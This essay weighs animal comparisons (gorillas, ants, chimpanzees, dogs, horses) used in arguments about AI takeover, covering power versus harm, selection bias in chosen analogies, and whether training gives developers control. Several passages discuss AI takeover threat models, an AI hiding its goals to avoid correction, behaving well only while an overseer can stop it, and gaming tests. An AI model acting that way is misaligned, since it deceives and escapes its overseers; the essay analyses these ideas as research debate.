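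Hanson had made a related point two decades earlier, when Yudkowsky told him that no past situation was similar enough to AI to supply a frequency. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) answered that such claims form a class of their own, so researchers could collect predictions of events supposedly unlike any other and see how many came true. Someone objected in the same thread that people can't just make up a class when none is immediately obvious. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the class "species much more intelligent than those before it".

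Vivek S, a commenter on AgentMa's essay, defended setting precedent aside when there is a known mechanism. Electricity, television and the internet didn't automate all human mental work, but Vivek S doesn't find this persuasive evidence that AI won't, because it is much clearer how AI could. On whether AI will take power from humans, Vivek S sees no good alternative to conceptual thinking, but admits that no approach is especially good.

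Knowledge of a mechanism has outweighed precedent before. In 1940 no single bomb had destroyed a city centre, but the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium could do it. They could ignore the record of earlier explosives because experiments had already shown how much energy a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. Nobody has measured how much control a given advantage in intelligence brings, so the proposed mechanism for AI risk has much weaker support, and precedents should still be given some weight.

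AgentMa's charge doesn't apply to people who say beforehand what would change their minds. Carlsmith did this in 2021 with his remark about AI agents breaking out of contained environments. Years of increasingly capable agents that never tried to break out would have been a reason to lower his estimate. The charge is harder to answer for someone who rejects the leopards and the coerced populations as precedents for safety because AI is different, but accepts the gorillas as a precedent for danger. The same difference would rule out the gorillas too, unless some mechanism explains why only that precedent applies to AI.

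## Whether power over other animals predicts harm to them

Species comparisons involve two inferences. The first is that a more capable group gains power over a less capable one, and the second is that it then harms that group. Counting which side prevailed tests only the first. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017), a magazine article about Hawking's ant analogy, does not separate the two inferences. It moves from engineers who flood an anthill to computers with "life-and-death power over us", but computers with that power could also leave people alone.

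The probability that AI takes control and harms people is the probability that it takes control, multiplied by the probability that it harms people if it does. If these are 30% and 50%, the combined probability is 15%. The comparison with gorillas could be good evidence about whether AI will take control but poor evidence about whether it would then harm people.

### What the ant comparison has to assume

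In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the physicist Max Tegmark adds to Hawking's story that the builder discovers the anthill just before turning the water on. He says the ants die because "your goals weren't aligned with the goals of the ants".

As an argument about AI, the story needs four premises:

1. The AI has a project that changes the physical world on a large scale.
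2. The project uses land, water, energy or something else that people need.
3. The AI gives human interests less weight than the cost of sparing people.
4. People can't stop the project or get out of its way.

The fourth premise is the claim about power, and the other three link power to harm. The story illustrates all four but gives no reason to believe that any of them holds for AI.

The third premise is the least obvious. Suppose the ants stand to lose *L*, the builder counts that loss at a fraction *w* of its full size, and the builder would lose *c* by sparing them, with both losses measured in the same units. The builder spares the ants if *wL* is greater than *c*. If *w* is zero, the builder will flood the anthill to avoid even a tiny loss. If *w* is small but positive, the outcome depends on *c*. For example, a builder who would never redesign a dam for an anthill might move the anthill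 if that took five minutes.

An AI might have to give up very little or a great deal to spare people. A superintelligence that could use resources beyond the Earth might lose little by leaving people theirs. If sparing humanity meant giving up one ten-thousandth of everything it could ever use, it would need to value human survival only slightly more than that fraction. But early on, it might have only the Earth's resources. People might also try to switch it off or build a rival, a risk that ants don't pose to people building a dam.

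In Undark's version of the anthill comparison, the engineers "don't care or even notice" that the anthill is there, while in Tegmark's the builder finds it and goes ahead anyway. Only Tegmark's version fits an AI trained on human writing, because such an AI would know that people exist and don't want to die.

Writers who worry about AI mostly agree that the danger lies in this sort of indifference. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that nearly all careful accounts of superintelligence reject the idea of a robot uprising and treat spontaneous hostility as a human trait that people wrongly project onto machines. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, call the danger "cognitive indifference", in which a superintelligence optimises the planet's resources without regard for whether humanity exists. But saying that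 an AI would be indifferent to humans is also a claim about what it would care about, and that claim needs its own support.

### How the ants are doing

Ants remain abundant, although the anthill in Hawking's story is destroyed. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) conservatively estimates that there are 20 quadrillion of them, or about 2.5 million for every person. They weigh more than all wild birds and wild mammals combined, according to the same team's article *Earth harbours 20,000,000,000,000,000 ants* (2022). The article also warns that insect numbers are falling worldwide because of habitat destruction, chemicals, invasive species and climate change. Data on insects are scarce, so it is hard to say how far ants share in the decline.

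People have long been indifferent to most ants, but ants survive because human projects cover only part of the land and because ants need little that people want. Humans need farmland, fresh water and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, so they would probably cope less well with an indifferent AI. Even so, a single project, such as a dam that floods one valley, would do only local damage. For Hawking's anthill analogy to support a conclusion about human extinction, the argument needs a fifth premise, that the AI's projects would leave people nowhere to live.

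### Gorillas and chimpanzees

Apes are faring much worse than ants, although far more people care about them. The largest survey of western lowland gorillas and central chimpanzees found more than 360,000 gorillas and nearly 130,000 chimpanzees. Both totals were higher than researchers had expected, but the gorillas were declining by 2.7% a year (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Gorillas and chimpanzees*). CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2023), a report for the treaty on trade in endangered species, gives a projection of around 300,000 gorillas by 2020. If the decline continued at the same rate, there would be about 250,000 now, and the population would halve every 25 years.

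The eastern gorilla has two subspecies. Grauer's gorilla has declined by roughly 60% in about 20 years, to fewer than 7,000, while mountain gorillas have increased from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000. These figures come from *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), published by Senckenberg, the German research institute whose scientist led the assessment.

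Fewer than 300,000 chimpanzees remain across all four subspecies, according to *Chimpanzee*, a profile by the conservation group WCS. The western subspecies declined by 80% between 1990 and 2014, to an estimated 35,000 (Mongabay's *Western chimpanzee numbers declined by more than 80 percent* (2017)). The conservation union IUCN (2016) lists the chimpanzee as Endangered and expects the losses to continue.

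*GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018*, a summary by the gorilla charity Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe, says that all 14 subspecies of great ape are declining except the mountain gorilla. Three claims about power fit the trends in these 14 subspecies to very different degrees.

| Claim | Great ape subspecies it fits |
|---|---|
| Their fate depends on humans | 14 of 14 |
| Their numbers are falling | 13 of 14 |
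| They have died out | 0 of 14 |

None of the 14 kinds of nonhuman great ape has gone extinct, but that may change. CITES warns that poachers kill most kinds faster than the rate projected to drive them extinct. The 14 are also not independent cases, because humans are the dominant side in each. Still, the evidence fits Bostrom's claim that the gorillas' fate depends more on humans than on gorillas much better than it fits the claim that dominated species die out.

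Most of the harm to apes isn't much like the harm to Hawking's ants, which comes from indifference. Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *The APES Atlas*, which covers 70 gorilla sites, lists hunting as the most widespread threat, followed by logging, agriculture and mining. Hunters want the gorillas' meat, and farmers kill apes that raid their crops. Even people who like apes can harm them, because human respiratory viruses spread to apes that are used to visitors and often kill them.

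The closest real match to Hawking's dam is probably in Sumatra, where a hydropower development, gold mining, poaching and small farms threaten the Tapanuli orangutan. CITES estimates that about 767 remain. In West Africa, almost 100 existing, planned or potential hydropower projects threaten western chimpanzees. Planners may well know about the apes, as Tegmark's builder knew about the ants. Some lenders now require companies to consult ape specialists before building in ape habitat, so the apes' interests have some weight in these plans.

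### One species of gorilla, two outcomes

Mountain gorillas and Grauer's gorillas belong to the same species, and the gap in intelligence between them and humans is presumably the same, so that gap can't explain why mountain gorillas increased while Grauer's gorillas declined. What people wanted and could afford explains much more. Nearly all the mountain gorilla sites in the atlas report every category of conservation work, and daily monitoring and veterinary treatment contributed substantially to the recovery. In much of the Grauer's gorilla's range, armed groups control small mines, and hunting for meat accompanies the mining.

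This isn't a clean experiment, because mountain gorillas live in a small area, which makes them easier to guard, and eastern Congo has seen decades of conflict. But outcomes vary similarly among Grauer's gorillas. Their numbers have stayed fairly stable for two decades in the Oku Community Reserve and the Nkuba Conservation Area, despite the turmoil around them.

A speaker in a Big Think video says that gorillas could save their species only by ganging up on humans, which they can't do. The speaker adds that humans never conspired against gorillas either: "We just don't care about them enough." That fairly describes what happened to Grauer's gorilla. Mountain gorillas, however, did not gang up on humans, and their population still grew by more than 60% because enough people cared about them.

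The gorillas' recovery also depends on people. Senckenberg reports that the gains could quickly reverse without continued protection. When COVID-19 stopped tourism, ape conservation lost money that normally paid for protection, and poaching increased. The gorillas had no influence over any of this. People who find the gorilla comparison frightening may reasonably object to such dependence even when the outcome is good.

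### Extinction, decline, exploitation, indifference and care

Gorillas and ants are a small part of the record of how humans have affected other animals. Ritchie (2021) counts more than 178 large mammal species that died out as humans spread, though researchers still disagree about how much a changing climate contributed. *Circling the drain* gives slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, in the last 520 years, about 1% of the more than 70,000 known vertebrate species. The true figure is higher, because many extinctions go unrecorded, especially among small animals.

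Decline is much more common than extinction. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel calculated in 2025 that the combined weight of wild mammals on land and at sea has fallen from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to 60 million. Their share of all mammal biomass fell from around half in 1850 to roughly 5% by 2020 (Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World’s Balance of Mammals* (2025)). Whaling and hunting caused much of the loss at sea.

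Livestock and pets now make up 59% of mammal biomass and humans 36%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Cattle alone account for 38%. The estimate for wild mammals is the most uncertain, because researchers have population counts for only about 6% of land species and must model the rest. But the counted species include most of those that add much to the total weight, and the wild share stays well below 10% under any reasonable assumptions.

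| Outcome | Example | What people wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Over 178 large mammal species, across many thousands of years | Probably food, in many cases |
| Decline | Wild mammals, down 70% by weight since 1850 | Meat, oil, land |
| Exploitation | Livestock, about 630 million tonnes | Meat, milk, wool, labour |
| Indifference | Most ants | Nothing from the ants |
| Care | Mountain gorillas | The gorillas' survival, and income from tourism |

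The livestock figure is from the Weizmann Institute's 2023 study, which estimated the total mass of wild land mammals at only about 20 million tonnes. Cattle have a very large total mass and are in no danger of extinction because people want to keep eating them. A species can therefore flourish while its members live short and unpleasant lives, so anyone arguing that power leads to harm has to specify whether the harm is to the species or to its members. An AI could treat people as livestock only if it had some use for them, which seems doubtful if it could do everything people do.

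People have come to treat animals with more care in some respects. Countries agreed to stop commercial whaling in 1986, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties* (2025) reports recoveries or better prospects for Kazakhstan's saiga antelope, the South African bontebok and the Guadalupe fur seal. But the total weight of domesticated animals has also risen by about 400% since 1850, and most of them are kept for human use, so these examples don't establish that capable beings become kinder as they get richer.

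A weaker party that is cared for doesn't necessarily get what it would choose. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals, and many owners love their dogs. But the owners decide how the dogs live, as with the cat Tia in Hinton's example.

This record can therefore support almost any estimate of the probability of harm given power. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that AI has a 30% chance of gaining control. If harm means a falling population and we judge by great apes, the chance of harm given power is 13 in 14, and the combined probability is about 28%. If harm means extinction and we judge by recorded vertebrate extinctions, the chance is about 1 in 100, and the combined probability is 0.3%. I would not trust either figure for AI, because both assume that an AI would have roughly the same goals that humans have had.

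### From human motives to an AI's

Power let humans choose among these outcomes, and their motives, which come from evolution and culture, largely determined which animals got which. People hunt gorillas because humans evolved to eat meat and because in some places gorilla is food. Other people cross the world to look at gorillas, perhaps because the animals' faces and families remind them of their own. An AI would have neither the appetite nor the affection unless its training produced something similar. Without these motives, neither the hunting of gorillas nor the veterinary care they receive is a guide to how an AI would treat people.

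Competition for land remains, in the form of logging, farming and mining. Proponents of the comparison reply that this is enough. They argue that an AI could harm people without wanting anything from them or feeling anything about them. Large projects use land and energy, resources help with almost any goal, and an AI that gives people no weight will take the resources they live on if it can use them. An AI whose goal doesn't include people gives them a *w* of zero, just as people planning a dam may not consider ants.

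This reply is the best version of the argument from animals to harm because it doesn't depend on AI having human motives. It applies only if AI and humans compete for the resources. Where they don't, indifference is fairly harmless, as human indifference is to most ants.

Critics answer that *w* won't be zero, because developers train AI to serve people. Matthew Barnett's prediction that AIs will fill human-shaped holes in society is a version of this view. The engineer who builds a dam, by contrast, was never trained to look after ants. If the ants had commissioned the dam, chosen the engineer and inspected the drawings, flooding their anthill would be an unexpected mistake.

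The critics are right that this is a large difference, and nothing in the history of gorillas or ants contradicts it. But training has to make *w* large enough, not just greater than zero. Many people who would step around an ant on the pavement would still build a dam that floods an anthill. Similarly, an AI with a slight concern for people would treat them well in every test where doing so barely interfered with its other goals, but might still sacrifice them when it interfered a lot.

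## How the choice of animal affects the weight of the comparison

Human power has affected gorillas, cattle, ants and dogs very differently, so someone predicting how AI would use power over people can get almost any answer by choosing the right animal. A comparison chosen for its answer is weaker evidence than one found by chance, and a short calculation shows how much weaker.

### Why not a golden retriever?

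When Ajeya Cotra compared building AI to raising a baby chimpanzee or a lion cub, she could have named a golden retriever instead, which people also raise and which seldom seriously injures anyone. Barnett suggested that she avoided the dog because it would have undermined her thesis, though he admitted that this was hard to know. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she got the idea from a podcast, so she may never have weighed the chimpanzee against other animals. The problem remains even if she didn't, because frightening comparisons are more likely to be remembered and repeated.

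The stories Cotra recalled were probably selected in a similar way. People have much more reason to retell the story of a chimpanzee that lived peacefully with a family for years and then killed someone than the story of one that lived peacefully and then moved to a sanctuary. She mentioned several cases of primatologists raising chimpanzees at home, but didn't say how many such animals never seriously hurt anyone.

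One reader of Barnett's post defended her choice of a chimpanzee. Many people compare AI to a child and assume that good parenting will produce a good AI, the reader wrote, and the chimpanzee is useful for showing that appearances can deceive. In this defence, the chimpanzee serves to prove that something is possible, and hand-picking an example for that purpose does no harm, just as someone who wants to prove that swans can be black should look for a black one. Barnett accepts this use, but he replied that he saw no particularly strong reason to think that appearances actually *are* deceiving in the case of AI, and a story about a chimpanzee can't provide one.

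Another reader thought the golden retriever was the more selective choice, because people have domesticated very few species and each one took a long time. Barnett answered that the dog is more like AI in one respect, since AI training selects for good behaviour and researchers don't generally breed chimpanzees for it. He was comparing the processes that produce animals and AIs, and the rarity of domesticated species doesn't answer that comparison, because developers don't pick their AI systems at random.

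Cotra objects to the Google Maps comparison because nobody writes an AI by hand. That is a good reason to compare AI to an animal rather than to ordinary software, but it doesn't favour the chimpanzee over the retriever, since nobody wrote either of them. She also said that making an AI is "much more like breeding or raising", and the word "breeding" fits the retriever better. To use the chimpanzee as evidence, Cotra would need to show that AI training shapes temperament less reliably than dog breeding does. She may be right, but the support would have to come from research on AI.

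### From Butler's horses to Smith's tiger

Over more than 150 years, writers who compared machines with animals have reached very different conclusions, sometimes from the same animal. Hand-picking therefore matters more than it would if they had all agreed.

Butler's article *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in the newspaper The Press in June 1863, used horses and dogs to reassure readers. The University of Oxford's *Related to Speculation regarding the future evolution of mind (c.1850-1940)* reproduces the passage. Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would "probably" be better off domesticated than wild. People mostly treat their animals kindly, he wrote, and machines would be kind too because they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. He wrote that people would love to see two steam engines produce offspring,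 so not every line can be taken at face value. But he clearly treated power and harm as separate, since he expected machines to hold "the real supremacy over the world" and still treat people well.

Butler noticed that this kindness would last only as long as machines needed people in order to reproduce, and he thought they might eventually reproduce by themselves. Horse numbers later fell steeply in Britain and many other countries after engines took over the animals' work, so a writer in 1960 could have used the same animal to make a much gloomier point.

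Nine years later, in his novel *Erewhon*, Butler used the same animals but changed the verdict. He gave almost the same words about horses, dogs and kind treatment to people who accept the rule of machines, but the speaker who reports their view calls that future "dishonourable" and sees a danger in how many people accept it. The two passages describe people's treatment of horses in the same way but differ on whether being well treated makes up for losing one's independence. No fact about horses can settle that question.

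In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for BBC radio, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) put animals in the machine's place, saying that the pig or the rat might one day supersede humanity. He said people no longer worry about this because they have lived with pigs and rats for a long time without the animals getting much cleverer, and they expect any such change to take millions of years. But he thought that if machines were to overtake people, it would almost certainly happen within a thousand years. He raised the matter while discussing why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. Even if they could keep control by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Turing therefore used the pig and the rat to make points about timing and wounded pride, and his comparison provides no evidence about how a superior being treats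 an inferior one.

Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, used pets to describe the best that people could hope for after losing control to computers. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for Life magazine, imagined a computer in charge of a country's economy or nuclear defences that came to value its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky told him that people might never regain control from such computers and would survive "at their sufferance". He added: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." When Darrach asked why people couldn't simply unplug the machine, Minsky answered that switching off a system that runs a whole economy is like cutting off the economy's food supply. That argument is about dependence on computers and would be just as strong without the comparison to pets.

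Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the comparison with dogs in a friendlier sense. In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, Liversidge (1987) asked him whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily, and that he could picture a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". Elsewhere in the interview, Liversidge asked whether it depressed him that chess computers were getting so strong, and Shannon replied that he was "rooting for machines". TechRadar quotes the two remarks as a single statement and presents it as a warning about superintelligent AI. The magazine Omni had printed a slightly different version of the interview, so its editors may have joined the remarks. Readers who see only the combined quotation don't learn that Shannon mentioned dogs in an answer about friendship.

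The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) began *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* by describing how his pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger while trying to move a towel. He reflected that a tiger would have killed him. People generally keep pets smaller and weaker than themselves, he wrote, so that they can train them and, if necessary, restrain them. He concluded that people will spend the rest of their lives "sleeping next to a tiger", because AI will soon be more intelligent than they are, if it isn't already.

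However, a tiger is dangerous because it is strong, whereas Bostrom used the chimpanzee's strength to show that strength does not decide a species' fate. The two points are compatible, because a tiger can easily kill its owner even though humans decide whether tigers survive. But they show how much a comparison's meaning depends on which fact about the animal the speaker picks. Two months earlier, in *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) had compared asking what a godlike AI would do to ants asking, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills in 2025. This comparison suggests something different, because the ants can't foresee their future at all, whether good or bad.

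| Comparison | Animal | Whose place it takes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Horse and dog | Humans | Machines will rule and be kind |
| Butler, in the novel | Horse and dog | Humans | Accepting this future is dishonourable |
| Turing | Pig and rat | Machines | Machines could overtake people much sooner than animals could |
| Minsky, quoted by Darrach | Pets | Humans | Becoming pets would be a lucky outcome |
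| Shannon, interviewed by Liversidge | Dog | Humans | People and robots could be friends |
| Smith, 2025 | Ants | Humans | The future seems unknowable |
| Smith, 2026 | Tiger | AI | Living beside a superior being is dangerous |

Pets or domestic animals stand for humans in four of the seven rows, and the conclusions range from friendship to dishonour. So a speaker can choose the animal, whose place it takes, and which part of its life to mention. Each choice makes it easier to find a comparison that suits the conclusion.

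### What a hand-picked comparison is worth

Suppose someone treats animal cases as evidence about whether advanced AI would be dangerous to people. Each case either favours the conclusion that it would be dangerous or doesn't. The probability that a case favours this conclusion is 0.6 if the conclusion is true and 0.3 if it is false. These numbers are invented, and using them is generous to the comparisons because it assumes that animals are a guide to AI at all.

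If the speaker draws one case at random and it favours the conclusion, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.3, or 2. A listener who gave the conclusion a 20% probability should raise it to 33%.

Now suppose the speaker knows ten cases and mentions only the most favourable. The listener learns that at least one of the ten was favourable. If the conclusion is true, the chance that all ten are unfavourable is 0.4^10, or about 0.0001, so the speaker will almost certainly find a favourable one. If the conclusion is false, that chance is 0.7^10, or about 0.028, so the speaker will still find one about 97% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9999 divided by 0.972, or about 1.03.

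| Cases the speaker can choose from | Chance of finding a favourable one if the conclusion is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 84% | 51% | 1.65 | 29% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% | 1.19 | 23% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 97% | 1.03 | 20.5% |

The comparison and the facts about the animal are the same in every row. Only the number of alternatives changes, and the listener usually doesn't know that number. Doubt about how the speaker chose is enough to remove most of the comparison's weight as evidence. If a listener thinks it equally likely that the speaker drew one case at random or picked the best of ten, the likelihood ratio is about 1.26.

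A speaker who reports all ten cases gives the listener much more evidence. Suppose six favour the conclusion and four don't. Each favourable case has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each unfavourable case has a ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.7, or about 0.57. The six favourable ratios multiply to 64 and the four unfavourable ones to about 0.107, so the full report has a likelihood ratio of about 6.8. That would raise the listener's probability for the conclusion from 20% to 63%. This assumes that the cases are independent, but comparisons in which humans are always the dominant species are far from independent, so the true ratio would be much closer to 1.

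A full report can also count against the conclusion. If only four of the ten cases were favourable, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.56, and belief would fall from 20% to 12%. A hand-picked case can't have this effect, because a speaker who found nothing suitable would not mention an animal.

The calculation shows that a listener needs to know how a speaker chose an animal before treating the comparison as evidence. It doesn't show that Cotra or anyone else searched through ten animals. It also doesn't apply to comparisons used only as illustrations, which need to be clear rather than typical.

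### The same test for reassuring comparisons

People who expect AI to be safe can choose comparisons with tools, domesticated animals and well-raised children. On the numbers above, a case has a 0.7 probability of being reassuring if AI is safe and 0.4 if it is dangerous. A reassuring case drawn at random would have a likelihood ratio of 1.75 in favour of safety. The most reassuring of ten would have a ratio of about 1.01, no better as evidence than the most alarming of ten.

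Tools are weak evidence about whether an AI would try to take control. None has ever tried to take control of its owner, but tools such as toasters can't make plans, so we can learn very little from even a million of them about something that could plan to take control. Cotra and her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also discussed human creations that nobody fully understands, such as the economy. Both had some sympathy with the fear that the economy already works against people, so a wider sample of things people have made is less reassuring than a sample of simple tools.

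Domesticated animals were selected in a different way. Over many generations, breeders kept the ones that were easiest to live with, which is why their descendants tend to be friendly. A golden retriever shows that selection can produce a reliably gentle animal, and the chimpanzee shows that a kind upbringing can fail, but neither example shows how often a process like AI training succeeds.

Speakers on both sides of the argument have used comparisons with children. In the optimistic version, AI is the child, people are the parents, and a good upbringing usually works. Wiblin mentioned an analogy of Cotra's in which people are the child, who has to choose which of several very clever adults should manage the child's life. The baby in Hinton's comparison also stands for humanity. Someone who cites well-raised children as evidence that AI will be safe has chosen to cast AI as the child, and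 also needs a reason to think that AI shares whatever makes human children respond to good parenting.

### Which comparisons people challenge

Barnett complains that audiences object to comparing AI with domesticated animals but not with aliens. Another participant in the discussion thought he was probably right about the pattern but explained it differently. People have limited time and prefer to spend it criticising bad arguments for conclusions they think are false. Their silence about a bad argument for a conclusion they accept doesn't mean they think the argument is good.

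The participant added that if people wrongly expect a catastrophe, they lose the benefits of AI for a while and slightly increase other risks to humanity, whereas if they wrongly expect no catastrophe, everyone dies. This difference in harm could justify checking reassuring arguments more carefully before acting on them, but it doesn't make an alarming comparison any more likely to be accurate.

Limited time is a fair excuse for the critics, but their uneven criticism can still mislead someone who hears only the comparisons that survive it. Suppose a community produces five alarming comparisons and five reassuring ones, all equally good, and its members talk one another out of four of the reassuring ones and one of the alarming ones. A newcomer then hears four alarming comparisons and one reassuring one, even if nobody has said anything false. Using the same numbers as before, treating these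 five as a fair sample gives a likelihood ratio of about 9, while the full ten give about 2.

Another reader made the simpler point that nobody accepts every analogy and that it is sensible to reject irrelevant ones. That is right, but one can still check whether a critic is being consistent. A critic who rejects a comparison should give a reason and see whether it also counts against the comparison they favour. For example, if dogs are irrelevant because AI didn't evolve alongside humans, chimpanzees are irrelevant for the same reason.

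### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to state the claim before naming the animal. Cotra could have said that rewarding good behaviour doesn't guarantee good motives, and then mentioned the chimpanzee. Listeners would then know which features of the chimpanzee matter, and needn't imagine an AI with a violent temper. But this doesn't stop a speaker from picking the one animal in ten that supports the claim.

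Chris Leong's proposal to pair each comparison with a plausible rival makes the selection more visible, but it doesn't restore the lost evidence. A speaker who knows ten cases can almost always find one alarming and one reassuring example, whatever the truth about AI. On the numbers above, the likelihood ratio for such a pair is about 1.02. The benefit comes from the explanation that has to go with the pair.

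The speaker can also choose a weak rival comparison. A defender of the interview pointed out that Wiblin had followed Cotra's chimpanzee with the comparison to tools, which seems to be what a fair discussion requires. Barnett answered that few well-informed optimists thought AI was like Google Maps, so the rival was easy to beat. It would be better to let someone who disagrees choose the second animal.

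The most demanding remedy is to set the sampling rule before looking at any outcomes. The researcher decides which cases count, how to score them and how many to collect, and then reports all of them. For Cotra's comparison, the rule might be to include every species that people have reared from birth in their homes, and to record how often the animals seriously injured their keepers. This rule would prevent anyone from leaving out the dogs or the chimpanzees.

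Even so, the person who writes the rule greatly influences the result. If each animal counts once, dogs and cats will dominate the count and the result will be reassuring. If each species counts once, the chimpanzee has as much weight as the dog. The rule must also define a serious injury, or Smith's rabbit might count as an attack. Researchers could publish results under several rules, and a conclusion that held under all of them would deserve more trust, but it would still only be about animals in people's homes.

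Cotra called analogies "really leaky" and said that the field desperately needs good empirical tests. She proposed one that would examine the claim behind her chimpanzee comparison. Researchers would train a capable AI in a simulated environment full of buttons, levers and secret passages, under a weaker overseer who could see only some of them. The AI would find ways to cheat, and the overseer would at first reward it by accident, then realise the mistake and start punishing it. Once the AI was behaving well, researchers would see what it did when it had a new chance to cheat and understood that the overseer couldn't stop it. If it cheated, it would have learned to behave well only when the overseer could stop it, and Cotra fears that the keeper of a charming young chimpanzee fails to notice the same pattern. She warned that AIs might game such tests and that people might read too much into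 the results. Researchers could also pick the most frightening demonstration from many attempts, so they would need to report the AIs that didn't cheat as well.

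## Whether human control over how AI is made breaks the comparison

Researchers could run tests like Cotra's because people make AI. Developers choose its training data, decide what to reward, and can examine a system before anyone uses it. Apes had no such control over how humans evolved. Carlsmith considered this difference a more important objection to the chimpanzee argument than the one about mice. He wrote that humans will be able to control many aspects of how they "build and empower" new agents, but in a note he left open whether this control will be adequate.

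Some critics argue that because apes didn't invent humans, what happened to apes is no evidence at all about AI. That amounts to giving the comparison a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

### What steering can change

The blunt version is right about an AI's goals but goes too far about its power. A government that trains its own army can do a lot to make the soldiers loyal. But the training doesn't make the army weaker, and armies have overthrown the governments that trained them.

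Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that a superintelligence could take control if it tried, and a 50% chance that it would try. The combined chance is 30%. If good training cuts the chance that it would try to 5%, the combined chance falls to 3%, but the chance that it could take control if it tried is still 60%. The gorilla comparison, if it is evidence of anything, is evidence about that 60%, so the fact that nobody trained the first humans is a poor reason to ignore the comparison when estimating what a superintelligence could do.

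People can also limit an AI's power directly, by not building it or by restricting what it can access. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* calls this "option control" and stresses that it can be partial, so an AI might have a few risky ways to rebel instead of none or hundreds. Chimpanzees never had the chance to keep fire away from early humans. But these limits make AI agents less useful, which is why companies give them access to computers and money. The limits also work by keeping an AI from becoming very powerful, so they give no reason to think a very powerful one would be harmless.

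### Breeders and wild animals

People who choose which AI systems to release are in a position more like a dog breeder's than a gorilla's. Boudry and Friederich make this argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, in reply to the researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition among AIs would amount to natural selection and would favour selfish ones. They answer that it matters who does the selecting, since many dog breeds are meek because people bred them that way. GPT-5 likewise exists because people developed it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted its rivals in the wild.

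Boudry and Friederich don't think this makes AI safe. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select the AIs that are best at killing. Domesticated animals can "go feral" once people stop controlling their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AIs began copying themselves and competing without supervision.

Their argument leaves out instrumental convergence, the route to power that worries Carlsmith most, which they say is outside the scope of their paper. They do discuss an AI that works out what its developers are selecting for and hides its real motives. They reply that this argument is circular, because such an AI would have to be selfish already. That is a fair answer if the question is how selfishness evolves, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because an AI with any long-term goal, even an unselfish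 one, might hide it to stop developers from changing it.

### The book and its critics

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that people train AI but deny that training gives people much say in what it will want. Like others before them, they point to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing but produced creatures that crave ice cream. Unlike the apes, evolution had enormous influence over what humans became, yet humans still came to want things other than reproduction. If AI companies are in evolution's position, steering matters much less than Carlsmith's objection suggests.

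However, evolution was a much cruder process than engineering. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that it had no overseer who could pause it, try clever test cases and make changes. Carlsmith adds that evolution couldn't point human motives directly at spreading genes, because until recently no human had that concept. An AI trained on human writing learns early what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean. Carlsmith grants that it could know what honesty is and not care about it, but developers can at least work with a concept the AI already has.

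Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a broader attack in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and wrote that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They complain that the book offers parables instead of evidence. Its main chapter on why AIs will have the wrong goals devotes about 800 words to a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 to an imaginary company with an AI named Mink, but cites almost no research on real systems. The three don't demand proof from an actual hostile superintelligence, but they want the theory to predict something about earlier systems, since otherwise nobody can test it in time.

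They also think training is unlike evolution. Natural selection can only change the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, adjusts all the connections in the network directly. They therefore compare training to learning within one lifetime, which can shape a person's values. For example, someone raised where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree.

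That is an analogy too, and a forum user known as S.K. attacked it as one in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replying that people also grow up in cultures that condemn extramarital sex and have it anyway. Each side has picked a norm that suits its argument. The examples probably differ because people have a strong sex drive that their upbringing didn't create, and no comparable drive to charge interest. So the two examples don't show whether an AI picks up any strong drive that its developers didn't intend, which only research on AI can settle.

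Barnett and colleagues give more weight to how AI behaves in use. They point out that millions of people use these systems every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because developers trained the AI until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by this reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

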